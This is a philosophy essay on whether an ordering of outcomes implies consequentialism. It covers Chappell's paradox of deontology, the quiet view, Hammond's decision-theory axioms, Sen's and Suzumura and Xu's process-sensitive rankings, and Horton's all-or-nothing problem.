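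Setiya concludes that consequentialists need not kill, but this depends on how he defines them. According to Chappell's *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017), Setiya's definition combines the claim that you should perform one of the available acts whose consequences you should prefer to all the rest with the claim that which consequences you should prefer doesn't depend on which of the people involved is you. If everyone should prefer Five Killings, someone who accepts both claims will tell Protagonist to do nothing.

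Chappell finds the definition both too strong and too weak. One reason to doubt the definition is that it leaves open why we should prefer Five Killings. If we should prefer it only because the sixth killing would be wrong, our preference can't also make that killing wrong.

Another difficulty is that a shared ranking may capture only part of a constraint. Portmore's *Consequentializing Constraints* attributes to Setiya and Dougherty the view that everyone has two ends. The first, which takes priority, is to minimize the number of promises broken in order to prevent other broken promises. The second is to minimize broken promises overall. Suppose two of your colleagues are each about to break a promise in order to prevent other people from breaking theirs, and you can stop both colleagues by breaking a promise of your own. The first end requires you to break it, because that leaves one such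 broken promise instead of two, but a constraint forbids it. We could rank promises broken to stop people like your colleagues lower still, but the same problem would arise when breaking one promise for that reason would prevent two others from being broken for the same reason.

Cox and Hammerton (2021), in *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints*, also argue that Setiya's 2018 account fails to capture some features of constraints. They are not responding to Chappell's paradox, but if constraints do have to be agent-relative, a deontologist has less reason to accept step 2, which lets a neutral observer share the preference that the constraint gives the agent.

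Setiya accepts what step 2 needs but has trouble with step 4. He noticed an odd implication of his view. We should prefer two ordinary murders to five, and Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five, so by transitivity we should prefer two ordinary murders to One Killing to Prevent Five. To make this less odd, he considers the events in order. If only a wrongful killing can save someone from a murderer, he thinks her situation is already as bad as if she were certain to die, because "the damage has been done." One Killing to Prevent Five therefore starts out as badly as Five Killings, and gets worse when the sixth person dies.

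In *The Cost of Constraints*, Chappell replies that this explanation undermines itself. If the damage is done when the murderers threaten the five, then saving them in this way achieves little, and it hardly matters whether Protagonist's attempt succeeds. Setiya would have to reject step 4.

Setiya could say that the five are beyond help only as long as saving them still requires a wrong act. Once Protagonist has committed the wrong, their prospects improve, and we have every reason to hope that they live. This reply keeps step 4 but undermines the explanation that One Killing to Prevent Five starts out badly and then gets worse, because it now gets worse by one death and then better by five lives. Setiya would need another reason to rank it below Five Killings.

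### Whether killing to save others is worse than killing for fun

A deontologist could keep step 4 and reject step 5 instead. Nair's ranking by clean and dirty hands shows how. If a killing committed to prevent other killings counts −10 and any other killing −1, we get these totals:

| Outcome | Total |
|---|---|
| Five Killings | −5 |
| One Killing to Prevent Five | −10 |
| Failed Prevention | −15 |
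| Six Killings | −6 |

Five Killings now ranks above One Killing to Prevent Five, and preventing the five murders makes a difference of 5, as it should for five ordinary murders, so there is no contradiction. But Failed Prevention ranks far below Six Killings, although the same six people die in both. This means we would have to hope that Protagonist is killing for fun and not trying to save anyone.

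Chappell thinks a killing can't be intrinsically worse because its motive is benevolent rather than cruel. In *A New Paradox of Deontology* (2020), his first version of the argument, he observed that deontologists have to put killing as a means in a special category. They can explain why it is worse than letting people die by pointing out that the killer uses his victim as a tool. But a man who kills for entertainment also uses his victim, and for a much worse purpose. Step 5 is therefore hard to reject, although rejecting it is consistent with the logic of ordering.

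### Rejecting the step from wrongness to preference

Most deontologists who have replied to Chappell reject step 2. He writes in *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote* that, except for Jake Zuehl and Andrew Moon, he thinks every deontologist who gave him feedback on the paper came to endorse the quiet view. A leading journal rejected the paper as uninteresting on the grounds that all contemporary deontologists are obviously quiet. But Chappell is reporting his impressions rather than survey results, and people who have just been shown a paradox about the robust view have a motive to disown it. Setiya, at least, has defended a robust view in print.

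A quiet deontologist agrees that Protagonist may not kill, but says that a neutral observer should hope he does. She can then accept steps 4 and 5 without contradiction. With the earlier numbers, the value of One Killing to Prevent Five returns to −1, which is what a consequentialist would assign.

This breaks the link between Sawin's ordering and preference. If we rank the outcomes by what Protagonist may do, Five Killings comes above One Killing to Prevent Five, but an observer should prefer One Killing to Prevent Five. Both rankings can be complete and transitive. The conditions on acceptability would give us the first ranking, which would show which acts Protagonist may perform but not what the rest of us should hope for.

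A reader of the 2021 post, whom Chappell addresses as Angra, reached a similar position through a story about a tribe of nomads. Two teenagers recklessly throw a rock around and injure Jane's knee, so she stays at home instead of gathering food near a cave. In the cave she would have caught a virus from bats and infected all 150 members of the tribe, who would have died. The world with the reckless teenagers contains more wrongdoing but is plainly preferable.

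Chappell answered that nobody could have foreseen this benefit, and that his principle holds only in general. But Angra also ranked One Killing to Prevent Five above Five Killings, where all the effects are foreseeable. Chappell found this surprising from someone who believes in constraints. He asked in what sense the killing is wrong if everyone is right to want Protagonist to kill, and why Protagonist should care about that kind of wrongness.

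Chris Howard's *Consequentialists Must Kill* offers a possible answer. Howard thinks our reasons not to kill come from the value of particular people, not from the features that make outcomes valuable, so they need not correspond to reasons for preferring one outcome to another. On this view, Protagonist should care about the wrongness of killing because he should care about the person in front of him, whatever outcome the rest of us hope for.

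Chappell replies that reasons can correspond even if they have different sources. A deontologist may decide that the killing is wrong and, for that reason, prefer that it not happen. This reply gives some support to step 2 but none to Sawin's conclusion. It fits Peterdjones's claim that any ordering of the states would come from the transitions.

A deontologist might refuse to discuss preferences and say that her theory is only about what to do. In a post that Philosophy News republished, Chappell answers that we can still ask which worlds to prefer, and that a theory that doesn't address the question must at least be compatible with some plausible answers. If every possible answer were absurd, the theory's verdicts about what to do couldn't all be true. Quiet deontology gives an answer without contradiction, so this challenge doesn't refute it, but Chappell objects that accepting it requires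 giving up too much.

### What the quiet view costs

Chappell illustrates the problem with a case he calls *Voting Footbridge*. A trolley will kill five people unless a robot pushes a large man into its path. The robot is controlled by a majority vote of the onlookers, who are one utilitarian and several quiet deontologists. The deontologists may think voting to push would make them complicit. But they hope the robot pushes, so they have no reason to vote against it. They should abstain and let the utilitarian decide.

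Chappell thinks the same applies to public policy. Some people oppose kidney markets, or vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, because they think such practices are wrong even when they save lives. A quiet deontologist who agrees that allowing them would have better results should, in his view, keep her objections to herself. Chappell suggests that if the president offers her a seat on a bioethics council, she should decline and recommend the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer.

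She can reply that real policies differ from trolley cases, because people who set out to violate rights for the greater good often misjudge the results. That would give her a reason to defend constraints in public, though not the reason she believes in them. Chappell accepts that this position is coherent, but doubts that it covers public policy. Someone who holds the quiet view also need not agree with utilitarians about which results are better. As Chappell notes, the view rules out only a special concern about other people acting wrongly, so she could even want to minimize violations of rights overall.

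The quiet view also fits badly with Otsuka's suggestion that constraints are based on a moral status that we must respect and not merely promote. Chappell asks why bystanders shouldn't also respect the sixth person's status by opposing the killing. If only Protagonist has a reason to care about that status, the constraint starts to look like a concern for his own moral purity.

Some quiet duties are plausible. A father at a shipwreck may have a duty to save his own daughter rather than two other children. A stranger on the shore can understand this and still hope that the two children survive instead. But the father's duty comes from his relationship with his daughter, which the stranger doesn't share. A constraint against killing is supposed to come from the victim's status, which is the same for every observer. The example therefore supports deontologists who base constraints on each person's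 responsibility for her own acts more than those who base them on the victim's rights.

Chappell's other objection is that the quiet view makes morality *lamentable*. A fully informed person may have to do things that an ideal spectator would wish she didn't do, and a quiet deontologist should want other people not to follow her theory, however competently they would follow it. Chappell (2026) concludes in *Replacing Unfortunate Norms* that either consequentialism is correct, or morality is lamentable and people of good will should work together against it. He thinks people could generally expect to be better off if others successfully followed utilitarian norms. For example, the six people near Otsuka's boulder would have better odds if somebody pushed.

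A quiet deontologist can admit that the truth about morality is unwelcome and still think it true. It is less clear how she should respond to the proposal to replace morality's norms with different ones. Suppose all six potential victims agree, before anyone knows who will be in danger, that Protagonist should kill one of them to save the rest. Their consent might make the killing permissible, in which case the moral truth would not be unwelcome. But if the person who would be killed never agreed, the other five's wish for different norms doesn't obviously give Protagonist permission to kill him, even if they all hope Protagonist will.

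## How decision theory and welfare economics treat the path to an outcome

Sawin argues from an ordering to consequentialism. The best-known theorem connecting the two, which the economist Peter Hammond proved in 1988, instead assumes a form of consequentialism and derives an ordering from it. Hammond's work belongs to a longer debate among economists about whether the way we reach an outcome matters, or only the outcome itself.

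### From consequentialism to an ordering

A *decision tree* is a branching diagram of a series of choices. At a *decision node* someone chooses which branch to follow, and at a *chance node* each branch has a known probability. Every path through the tree ends in a consequence.

*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) quotes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage that shows why the shape of a decision tree might seem irrelevant. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to order it with a radio for $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he reflects that if he already had the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. Whether he makes one choice or two, he can end up with the same things at the same total price. Savage thought the man would realize he had made an error.

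Hammond's theory is about a rule that tells us which branches are acceptable at each decision node. The rule always accepts at least one. Hammond, in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, gives three axioms for it:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule covers practically every finite tree that we can build from a given set of consequences.
- *Consistency*: the rule accepts the same branches at a node whether the rest of the tree stands alone or is part of a larger tree.
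- *Consequentialist choice*: which consequences the rule accepts depends only on which ones the tree makes available.

Hammond proves from these axioms that the consequences have a complete and transitive ordering. One consequence ranks at least as high as another if the rule accepts it when only those two are available. The ordering is complete because the rule must accept at least one of the two.

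To see why it is transitive, suppose a village has an empty plot that could become a playground, an orchard or a car park. The playground is acceptable when the orchard is the only alternative, and the orchard is acceptable when the car park is the only alternative. The village could arrange the choice among all three in several ways:

| Tree | At the January meeting | At the March meeting, if the village waits |
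|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose the playground or wait | Orchard or car park |
| 2 | Choose the car park or wait | Playground or orchard |
| 3 | Choose the orchard or wait | Playground or car park |

These trees make the same three results available, so by consequentialist choice the same results are acceptable in all of them. Suppose the car park is one. In tree 1 the village can get it only by waiting, so waiting must be acceptable. By consistency, the orchard is then acceptable in March, so it is an acceptable result too. If the orchard is an acceptable result, the same argument applied to tree 2 shows that the playground is as well. At least one of the three must be acceptable, and whichever it is, the playground is acceptable. In tree 3 the village can get the playground only by choosing it over the car park in March. By consistency, the playground must be acceptable when the car park is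 the only alternative, which is what transitivity requires.

Chance nodes also yield the *independence axiom*. Suppose there is an even chance that the county will take the plot for a road before March. If it doesn't, the village will choose between the playground and the orchard as it would have if no road had been planned. The playground therefore ranks at least as high as the orchard exactly when an even chance of the road or the playground ranks at least as high as an even chance of the road or the orchard.

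Vasco Grilo's forum post *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (2026) discusses Hammond's 1988 paper of the same name. In a comment on the post, Anthony DiGiovanni objected that the theorem shows only that a complete ranking can describe someone's behaviour, and that she need not have such a ranking in mind when she makes decisions. If she can't compare two options and picks one at random, the theorem treats them as tied.

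This is fair for a single pair of options, but with three options we can sometimes tell the difference. The guardian who found two schools unranked made choices that weren't transitive, so she must violate one of Hammond's axioms. If she avoids the money pump by remembering which places she has given up, she violates consistency, because what she accepts at a node then depends on her earlier choices.

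### What Hammond means by consequentialism

Unlike consequentialism in moral philosophy, Hammond's axioms don't mention goodness or explain why any act is right. Someone whose only goal is to own as many stamps as possible can satisfy all three.

A deontologist has little reason to accept Hammond's assumptions if they leave out how people get what they have. Suppose the gold is in either Yudkowsky's house or Yvain's, and a burglar can leave it there or move it to the other man's house. Under the ban on stealing, the only acceptable result is that whoever has the gold keeps it. The same two consequences are available whoever has it first, but which one is acceptable changes, so the ban violates consequentialist choice. In this respect Hammond assumes more than Sawin did. Sawin's endpoint assumption lets a verdict depend on the first state as well as the last, but in Hammond's theory it doesn't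 matter who has the gold to begin with.

Hammond also proves a converse. If an ordering of consequences is complete and transitive, and meets the independence axiom and a similar condition for events without known probabilities, then some rule for behaviour satisfies his axioms and fits the ordering. Sawin needed the stronger claim that everyone with such an ordering must follow that rule, and Hammond's result doesn't show this. A quiet deontologist can rank all outcomes in this way and still refuse to kill one person to save five.

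*Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (Hammond 1992) argues that we should maximize the expected sum of everyone's welfare. To reach this conclusion from his theorem, Hammond needs more assumptions. One is that each person's own risks matter, but not how they are correlated with other people's. Suppose a father can toss a coin to decide which of his two children gets a treat, or to decide whether both get one or neither does. Each child has an even chance either way, so the assumption rules out preferring one method to the other, even to avoid envy. Another assumption is that decisions affecting only one person should depend only on that person's welfare. Hammond defines welfare as whatever such decisions ought to maximize, so the word already has a moral meaning.

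### A treat for one of two children

In 1989 the economist Mark Machina published the most famous objection to this approach. A mother has two children, Lucy and Max, and one treat, which she can't divide. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either. She tosses the coin and Lucy wins. Max could now argue that she should toss again, because a minute ago she preferred tossing a coin to giving Lucy the treat, and she can still do either.

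The mother will naturally answer that Max has had his chance. But if the consequences are just "Lucy gets it" and "Max gets it", she faces the same choice as before. By consistency and consequentialist choice, she should toss again, and keep tossing as long as the tree allows.

Her original preference for the toss already violates the independence axiom. She is indifferent between Lucy getting the treat and Max getting it. Suppose she plans to give it to Lucy however the coin lands, then changes the plan so that Max gets it on tails. By independence, she should be indifferent between the two plans. The second plan is the fair toss, so she should not prefer the toss to giving Lucy the treat outright.

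The usual reply is that the toss belongs in the description of the consequence. Hammond says that critics often overlook how many familiar objections we can answer by extending what counts as a relevant consequence, though he names Machina as one of the few who understood the theory. Suppose the mother gives the value 1 to a child's getting the treat by a single fair toss, 0 to a child's getting it without a toss, and −1 to a child's getting it after she has ignored the result of an earlier toss. Tossing once is then better than choosing a child herself, and once Lucy has won, giving her the treat is better than tossing again, so the mother is maximizing expected value.

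This is the same move as consequentializing in moral philosophy, and it weakens Hammond's proof. His unrestricted domain includes trees that combine the consequences in any way. One of these would let the mother choose "Lucy gets the treat by a fair toss" without tossing a coin, but nobody could face that choice. Similarly, in the village example, if a playground agreed in January is a different consequence from a playground agreed in March, the three trees no longer have the same results, and we can't use a verdict about one to draw conclusions about another. Hammond could ask us to rank consequences in impossible trees too, but it is hard to see how anyone's behaviour could reveal such a ranking.

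### Sen's two kinds of outcome

The economist Amartya Sen calls the final result, apart from how it came about, a *culmination outcome*. A *comprehensive outcome* also includes the process that led to that result, such as who made the choice and what else they could have chosen. When Lucy gets the treat, the culmination outcome is the same whether her mother tossed a coin or picked her, but the comprehensive outcomes differ. In Nozick's theory, whether people's holdings are just depends on how they got them, so judging them also requires more than the culmination outcome.

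Suzumura and Xu (2006) quote one of Sen's examples in *Consequentialism and Non-Consequentialism*. An acquaintance invites you to tea, and you accept rather than go home. But if he offers you a choice of tea or some heroin and cocaine, you turn down both and go home. You choose tea over going home in the first case and the reverse in the second, so no single ranking of these two culmination outcomes fits both choices.

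The choices are consistent if we compare comprehensive outcomes, because having tea with a man who has just offered you cocaine is different from having tea with a man who hasn't. But you may care about the offer only as evidence of what sort of person your host is, and not care about the process for its own sake. The coin toss is a better example of a process that matters in itself, since the mother learns nothing about Lucy or Max from it.

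### Ranking outcomes together with the options

Suzumura and Xu include one part of the process, the set of available options, in the ordering. They rank pairs, each made up of an outcome and the menu it was chosen from. Becoming a baker when you could have been a clerk or a carpenter is a different pair from becoming a baker when you had no other option. They assume that this ranking is reflexive, complete and transitive.

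Three basic axioms describe how menus may affect the ranking:

- *Independence*: adding the same new option to both menus doesn't change how two pairs compare. (This is a different condition from Hammond's independence axiom.)
- *Simple indifference*: if you choose an outcome from a menu of two, it doesn't matter what the other option was.
- *Simple monotonicity*: choosing an outcome from a larger menu is at least as good as choosing it from a smaller menu contained in the larger one.

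Independence and simple indifference together imply that a menu can matter only through the number of options on it, because we can replace the rejected options one at a time without making the pair of outcome and menu better or worse. Suzumura and Xu admit that this is crude. A second car that differs from the first only in being slightly darker blue counts as a full extra option. They also point out that Sen's tea guest violates independence, since adding drugs to the menu reverses her ranking of tea and going home.

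They define four kinds of evaluator. Suppose being a baker is better than being a clerk when each is the only job available. In the table, "baker of 3" means becoming a baker with three jobs to choose from, and the other labels work the same way.

| Evaluator | What matters | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme consequentialist | The outcome only | Baker of 3 and baker of 1 tie, then clerk of 3 and clerk of 1 tie |
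| Strong consequentialist | The outcome, with the size of the menu breaking ties | Baker of 3, baker of 1, clerk of 3, clerk of 1 |
| Strong non-consequentialist | The size of the menu, with the outcome breaking ties | Baker of 3, clerk of 3, baker of 1, clerk of 1 |
| Extreme non-consequentialist | The size of the menu only | Baker of 3 and clerk of 3 tie, then baker of 1 and clerk of 1 tie |

Suzumura and Xu prove that independence and simple indifference, with one or two further axioms, exactly characterize each evaluator. For extreme consequentialism, the only further axiom needed is that, for every outcome, there is some larger menu from which choosing it is just as good as having it as the only option. For strong non-consequentialism, the added axiom is instead that choosing either of two options when both are available is better than having only the other.

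The remaining two evaluators both require that, for every outcome, some larger menu makes it better. Extreme non-consequentialism also requires all outcomes to tie when there is no choice. Strong consequentialism also requires *robustness*. Suppose one outcome is better than another both when each is the only option and when each comes from a given menu. Under robustness, it remains better after an option is added to the other outcome's menu.

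All four evaluators have complete, transitive orderings, including the two that Suzumura and Xu call non-consequentialist, so having such an ordering doesn't make someone a consequentialist in their sense. The evaluators differ in how much weight they give to outcomes and to menus, and many intermediate weightings are possible. For example, suppose an evaluator values being a baker at 5, being a clerk at 3, and each option on the menu at 1. This evaluator ranks becoming a clerk with four jobs to choose from (7) above becoming a baker with no other option (6).

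Sawin could reply that these orderings don't rank states as he meant them, or that if the menu matters, we should include it in the state. If he leaves menus out of the states, the strong non-consequentialist's ordering doesn't give one ranking of the states, because becoming a baker is sometimes better than becoming a clerk and sometimes worse, depending on the menu. If he includes them, he has an ordering, but so does someone who cares only about how many options people have.

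We may not be able to identify a strong non-consequentialist from her choices. Offered jobs as a baker, a clerk and a carpenter all at once, she becomes a baker, as a consequentialist would, because the menu is the same whichever job she takes. Her choices can differ from a consequentialist's when she chooses between menus. Suppose she can become a baker now, or give up that job and choose between the other two tomorrow. If she prefers the choice that leaves more options open, she will wait. The same three jobs were available in both cases, but she ends up with a different one, so she violates Hammond's consequentialist choice if the consequences are just jobs.

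### Menus in voting and bargaining

Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three outcomes, no general method can combine everyone's rankings into a social ordering while respecting unanimous preferences, comparing two outcomes only by how people rank those two, and avoiding a dictator. Suzumura and Xu treat everyone in Arrow's theorem as an extreme consequentialist. They show that if at least one person is an extreme consequentialist and at least one is a strong consequentialist, a method can satisfy a slightly weaker condition on comparisons along with Arrow's other conditions. In their method, society follows the strong consequentialist whenever she thinks one outcome better than another, and otherwise follows the extreme consequentialist. The strong consequentialist avoids being a dictator only because society may ignore her preference for larger menus when she thinks the outcomes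 equally good.

Suzumura and Xu's other application is a version of the ultimatum game in which a proposer chooses how to divide some money and a responder then decides how much money there will be to divide. They report that responders behave very differently when an 80–20 split in the proposer's favor was the only one available than when the proposer could have chosen 50–50. One of several possible explanations they accept is that responders resent a proposer who passes up a fair split, and so care about which splits were available as well as about the money. The experiments are evidence of what people care about, but they don't show whether people should care about it.

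### Utility and consequences in games

People sometimes seem to care about things that even a complete record of what everyone did would leave out. *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, a paper in *Economics and Philosophy*, gives the example of an argument with your friend Barbara. You can stay, leave calmly, or leave and slam the door. You might slam the door if you think Barbara would have shouted at you had you stayed, and leave calmly if you think she would have kept her voice down. Once you leave, she does neither, so the record doesn't distinguish the two cases. To distinguish them, a history-inclusive state would have to include what Barbara *would* have done as well as what she did.

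Game theorists usually assign a number, called a utility, to each way a game can end, and assume that players prefer strategies with higher expected utility. The paper compares this with a more basic condition, which it calls *preference-based consequentialism*. A player satisfies it if her preference between two strategies depends only on how likely each consequence is under each strategy, given what she believes the other players will do. She satisfies it if utilities attached to the consequences represent all her preferences, but she can also satisfy it when no such utilities exist.

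The paper's counterexample has three players, one of whom can't see everything the others have done. Among four of the possible endings, W, X, Y and Z, one player seems to be indifferent between W and X, and between X and Z, but to prefer W to Y and Y to Z. No utilities can fit these preferences, because the indifferences imply that W and Z have the same utility, while the other two preferences imply that W's is higher.

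She can still count as caring only about consequences because the condition never constrains her rankings in this game. It requires her to rank two strategies the same way under two different beliefs only if both beliefs give each strategy the same chances of each consequence, and no two different beliefs in this game do that.

The two ideas agree in games where the player has only two strategies, games where everyone can see all past choices, and games with only two players, neither of whom forgets what she has done or learned. This holds assuming that expected utilities of some kind represent the player's preferences, and that none of her strategies is at least as good as another under every belief and better under some.

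The counterexample also shows how much Hammond's proof depends on its unrestricted domain. He can compare any consequences because his rule has to cover every tree we can build from them. Within a single game, the player may never have to choose directly between W and Z. If we could offer her W, X and Z in trees like the village's, and she followed Hammond's axioms, she would have to be indifferent between W and Z because she is indifferent between W and X and between X and Z. If we also offered her W, Y and Z in such trees, she would have to prefer W to Z, so she couldn't keep all four of her preferences.

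## What must be added to an ordering to get consequentialism

Hammond's rule selects the acceptable branches from any number of alternatives, while Sawin's conditions cover only whether we may change one state into another. A deontologist who dropped all her objections and granted Sawin a complete ordering of states would therefore still not know what the ordering requires her to do.

According to *Progressive Consequentialism* (Jamieson and Elliot 2009), a consequentialist theory has at least three parts: an account of what makes consequences good, a "deontic principle" for how good they must be for an act to be right, and a decision about whether that principle applies to single acts, rules or something else, such as whole lives. An ordering of states supplies at most the first part. Suppose two people both rank states by how much pleasure they contain. One might require every act to produce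 as much pleasure as possible, while the other requires people to follow whichever rules produce the most. They will disagree about an act that breaks one of these rules but has the best outcome.

### Not making things worse

A nurse has a box of vaccine that expires tonight. She can leave it in her fridge (A), send it to a clinic where five people are waiting (B), or send it to one where ten are waiting (C). Suppose these states have values of 0, 5 and 10. A change is acceptable under this ordering if it doesn't lower the value.

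The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the name *Plain Consequentialism* to perhaps the most standard precise version of the theory. On this view, the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, and if several acts tie for best, any of them is right. With all three options open to the nurse, the two sets of verdicts are:

| What the nurse does | According to the ordering | According to Plain Consequentialism |
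|---|---|---|
| Leaves the box in the fridge | acceptable, by reflexivity | wrong |
| Sends it to the five | acceptable, because 5 is more than 0 | wrong |
| Sends it to the ten | acceptable | right |

C is at the top of the ordering, but Sawin's conditions don't require anyone to bring it about. Applying them again doesn't create that requirement. If the box goes to the five, the nurse may send it on to the ten, but by reflexivity she may also leave it where it is.

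We can make the ordering agree with Plain Consequentialism by reading R(A,B) more narrowly, as "you may change A into B if your only alternative is to leave A as it is". With those two options, Plain Consequentialism permits the change exactly when B is at least as good as A. But it doesn't permit the nurse to leave A as it is when B is better. So R(A,A) can't mean that the nurse may leave A as it is in that choice. It can only mean that you may leave A as it is when you can't do anything else, which is true but not very useful.

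If R(A,A) means that you may stay at A when you could do something better, a maximizer violates Sawin's conditions. Suppose she can change any of the nurse's three states into any other. She accepts only changes that end in C, including staying there. Two successive changes end where the second one ends, so together they are acceptable exactly when the second is. Her verdicts are therefore transitive and obey the two-wrongs rule. But she rejects staying at A or B, which violates reflexivity. On this reading, the conditions exclude maximizing consequentialism, the best-known form of the theory that Sawin wanted to derive from them.

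He could add a rule that we must always choose a state that ranks at least as high as every alternative, but this would have odd results because he built his ordering from permissions. Ruth may give the ring to Mary but must not take it back, so Mary ranks above Drawer and Safe. The rule would therefore require Ruth to hand over the ring at once, although her sister's will lets her keep it in the drawer.

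More generally, the rule lets you leave A as it is, rather than change it into B, only if it would also be acceptable to change B into A. Most people think that you needn't give a stranger your coat, but that once he has it, you may not take it from him. Someone who thinks that failing to help is as bad as harming will see no difference between these cases. Consequentialists tend to deny that the distinction between acts and omissions matters in itself, as Jamieson and Elliot point out. But this is an extra premise, which the deontologist didn't grant when she granted the ordering.

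### Improving the world, and what counts as leaving it alone

Jamieson and Elliot defend *progressive consequentialism*, according to which a right act is one that improves the world. This requires more than not making things worse, but less than doing what is best. They want to answer the complaint that consequentialism demands too much of people, without setting an arbitrary standard of what is "good enough". If we had to achieve 20% of the best possible result, somebody could reasonably ask why not 19.9%. Improvement seems as natural a standard as maximization. Progressive consequentialism would forbid the nurse to leave the box in the fridge, so this form of consequentialism violates reflexivity too.

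As it stands, the view permits her to send the box to the five, even if sending it to the ten takes no more effort. Jamieson and Elliot therefore add an efficiency requirement, which forbids an act if another that takes the same effort would do more good. This is sensible, but it means that whether going from A to B is acceptable depends on whether C is available and how much effort each change takes. An ordering of the three states includes neither fact.

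They also have to specify the baseline for improvement. The obvious choice, the value of the world when the agent acts, makes improvement depend partly on changes that have nothing to do with her. If the world is about to become vastly better for such reasons, she can do nothing, or even do some harm, and it will still be better than it was. If it is about to become vastly worse, she may have to make an enormous effort just to bring it back above its earlier level.

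The same difficulty affects reflexivity, because the world changes even when we leave it alone. Suppose a child has fallen into a pond and will drown within five minutes unless you pull him out. If you walk on, the world goes from a state in which he is alive to one in which he is dead. That is a step down in the ordering, so it is unacceptable, and reflexivity doesn't make it acceptable because the state has changed. A consequentialist would welcome this result. But if the child is too far out for anyone to reach, every option leads to a state in which he is dead, and all of them may be unacceptable.

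A defender could instead compare the future in which you act with the future in which you do nothing. Leaving things as they are would then mean letting the second future happen, including the drowning, and reflexivity would permit you to walk on even if you could easily save him.

Jamieson and Elliot reject measuring improvement against what would happen if the agent did nothing. Suppose that things will improve if she does nothing and get worse if she does anything else. She should plainly do nothing, but doing nothing can't improve on itself, so a view that requires improvement over this baseline recommends the least harmful act instead. Another possible baseline is what she would do if she followed her natural inclinations, but then morality would demand far more of Gandhi than of the fraudster Bernard Madoff.

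The baseline they settle on is how the world would be if the agent didn't exist. But a naturally kind person could suppress her kindness, do less good than she would have done without thinking, and still improve on a world without her. They answer that suppressing her kindness would probably take at least as much effort as acting on it, so the efficiency requirement would rule that out. A maximizer needs no baseline, because she compares the outcomes open to her with one another.

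### From pairs to larger sets of options

Sawin could therefore give up talking about changes and talk about choices, in which some of the available options are permissible and the rest are wrong. His ordering gives a verdict on each pair of options, and he needs a way to get from these to verdicts on three options or thirty. Sen formulated conditions on how the verdicts should fit together:

- *Contraction* (α): if an option is permissible, it remains permissible when we take away some of the others.
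- *Expansion* (γ): if an option is permissible in each of two sets, it is permissible in the set that combines them.
- *Paired expansion* (β): if two options are both permissible, then when we add further options, either both remain permissible or neither does.

Somebody who always takes the second-largest slice of cake violates contraction. Offered a small, a medium and a large slice, he takes the medium one. Without the large slice, the medium one is the largest, so he takes the small one instead.

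*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) reports Sen's result that choices satisfy both contraction and expansion if and only if some relation between pairs of options fits them all. An option is then permissible exactly when it ranks at least as high as each of the others. This relation need not be transitive.

Contraction and paired expansion together give a transitive ordering, provided at least one option is always permissible. The proof is much like Brown's, which uses a single dominance condition in place of these two.

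Choices can meet all three conditions without being choices of what is best. If the nurse only has to avoid making things worse, and the box starts in her fridge, all her options are permissible. These verdicts fit an ordering on which A, B and C tie. But if the box starts with the five, she may not bring it back to the fridge, so that ordering no longer fits. Meeting the conditions shows that choices from a given starting point come from the top of some ranking. It doesn't show that the ranking is by goodness, or that it stays the same when the starting point changes.

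### The all-or-nothing problem

Joe Horton's *all-or-nothing problem* is a harder test for the conditions. In one example, Muñoz's collapsing building, you could save either one person or two, and you would lose both arms either way. Pummer's *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019) discusses a version in which two children face a deadly threat. Similar cases go back to Derek Parfit in 1982. *The Ethics of Giving* quotes one in which you can save a stranger's right arm at great sacrifice to yourself, save both his arms at the same sacrifice, or do nothing.

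It again seems permissible to do nothing but wrong to save only one child, since saving both costs you no more. If we call the options Nothing, One and Two, the natural verdicts are:

| Available options | Permissible options |
|---|---|
| Nothing, One | Nothing, One |
| Nothing, Two | Nothing, Two |
| One, Two | Two |
| Nothing, One, Two | Nothing, Two |

Contraction holds, because Nothing and Two are permissible among the three and also in every pair that includes them. Expansion holds too, because Nothing and Two are each permissible against both of the other options and remain permissible when we combine the pairs. So we can work out the last row from the other three by asking which options lose to none of the others.

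But paired expansion fails, because Nothing and One are both permissible when they are the only options, and adding Two makes One wrong while Nothing and Two are permissible. No complete ordering can produce these verdicts, which have the same kind of intransitivity as Kamm's.

Anyone who grants Sawin a complete ordering and the rule of choosing a top-ranked state must therefore change a verdict. Suppose they keep the judgement that Two ranks above One. If Two also ranks above Nothing, they must give up their arms whenever they could save both children. If it doesn't, Nothing ranks at least as high as Two and so above One, and they may not give up their arms to save a child even when only that child is in danger. A demanding consequentialist will accept the duty to save both, but the ban on saving a single child is absurd.

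She could instead keep the ordering Two, One, Nothing and look for a more permissive rule. Muñoz considers a rule that permits every option above some baseline. If this rule permits Nothing, it must also permit One, which ranks higher. The efficiency requirement does forbid One, since Two takes the same sacrifice. Combined with permission to do nothing, it would give all the verdicts in the table. But progressive consequentialism doesn't grant that permission, because it requires improvement. Even with that permission, the efficiency requirement depends on how much you sacrifice in each act as well as on how the outcomes rank.

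Horton's own puzzle is about what to say to someone who won't save both. Suppose you dislike one of the children and are willing to save only the other. Horton accepts the principle that you ought to do a permissible act rather than a wrong one. It seems to follow that you ought to save neither child rather than save one, which would discourage you from a rescue you were ready to make.

Horton avoids this by saying that because you are willing to give up your arms, you are no longer permitted to do nothing, and ought to save both. Pummer raises two difficulties. Anyone who makes a sacrifice was willing to make it, so on Horton's view no sacrifice that people actually make for others goes beyond their duty, though Horton is aware of this. The view also implies that if you were ready to help but decided in the end to keep your arms, you did wrong, while somebody who never considered helping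 did nothing wrong.

Pummer rejects Horton's principle, or at least its use in advising people who have already ruled out an option. In his clearest case, one button saves a hundred children, and another saves the same hundred and also prevents a different child from losing a foot. Pressing either drops you into a pit of red-hot coals. You may press neither, but it is wrong to press the first button when pressing the second harms you no more. Yet it would be absurd to say that if you aren't going to save the foot, you must let the hundred children die. Pummer says you then have a *conditional permission* to press the first button. Similarly, if you aren't going to save both children from the deadly threat, you may save one or none.

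### Ranking and permission

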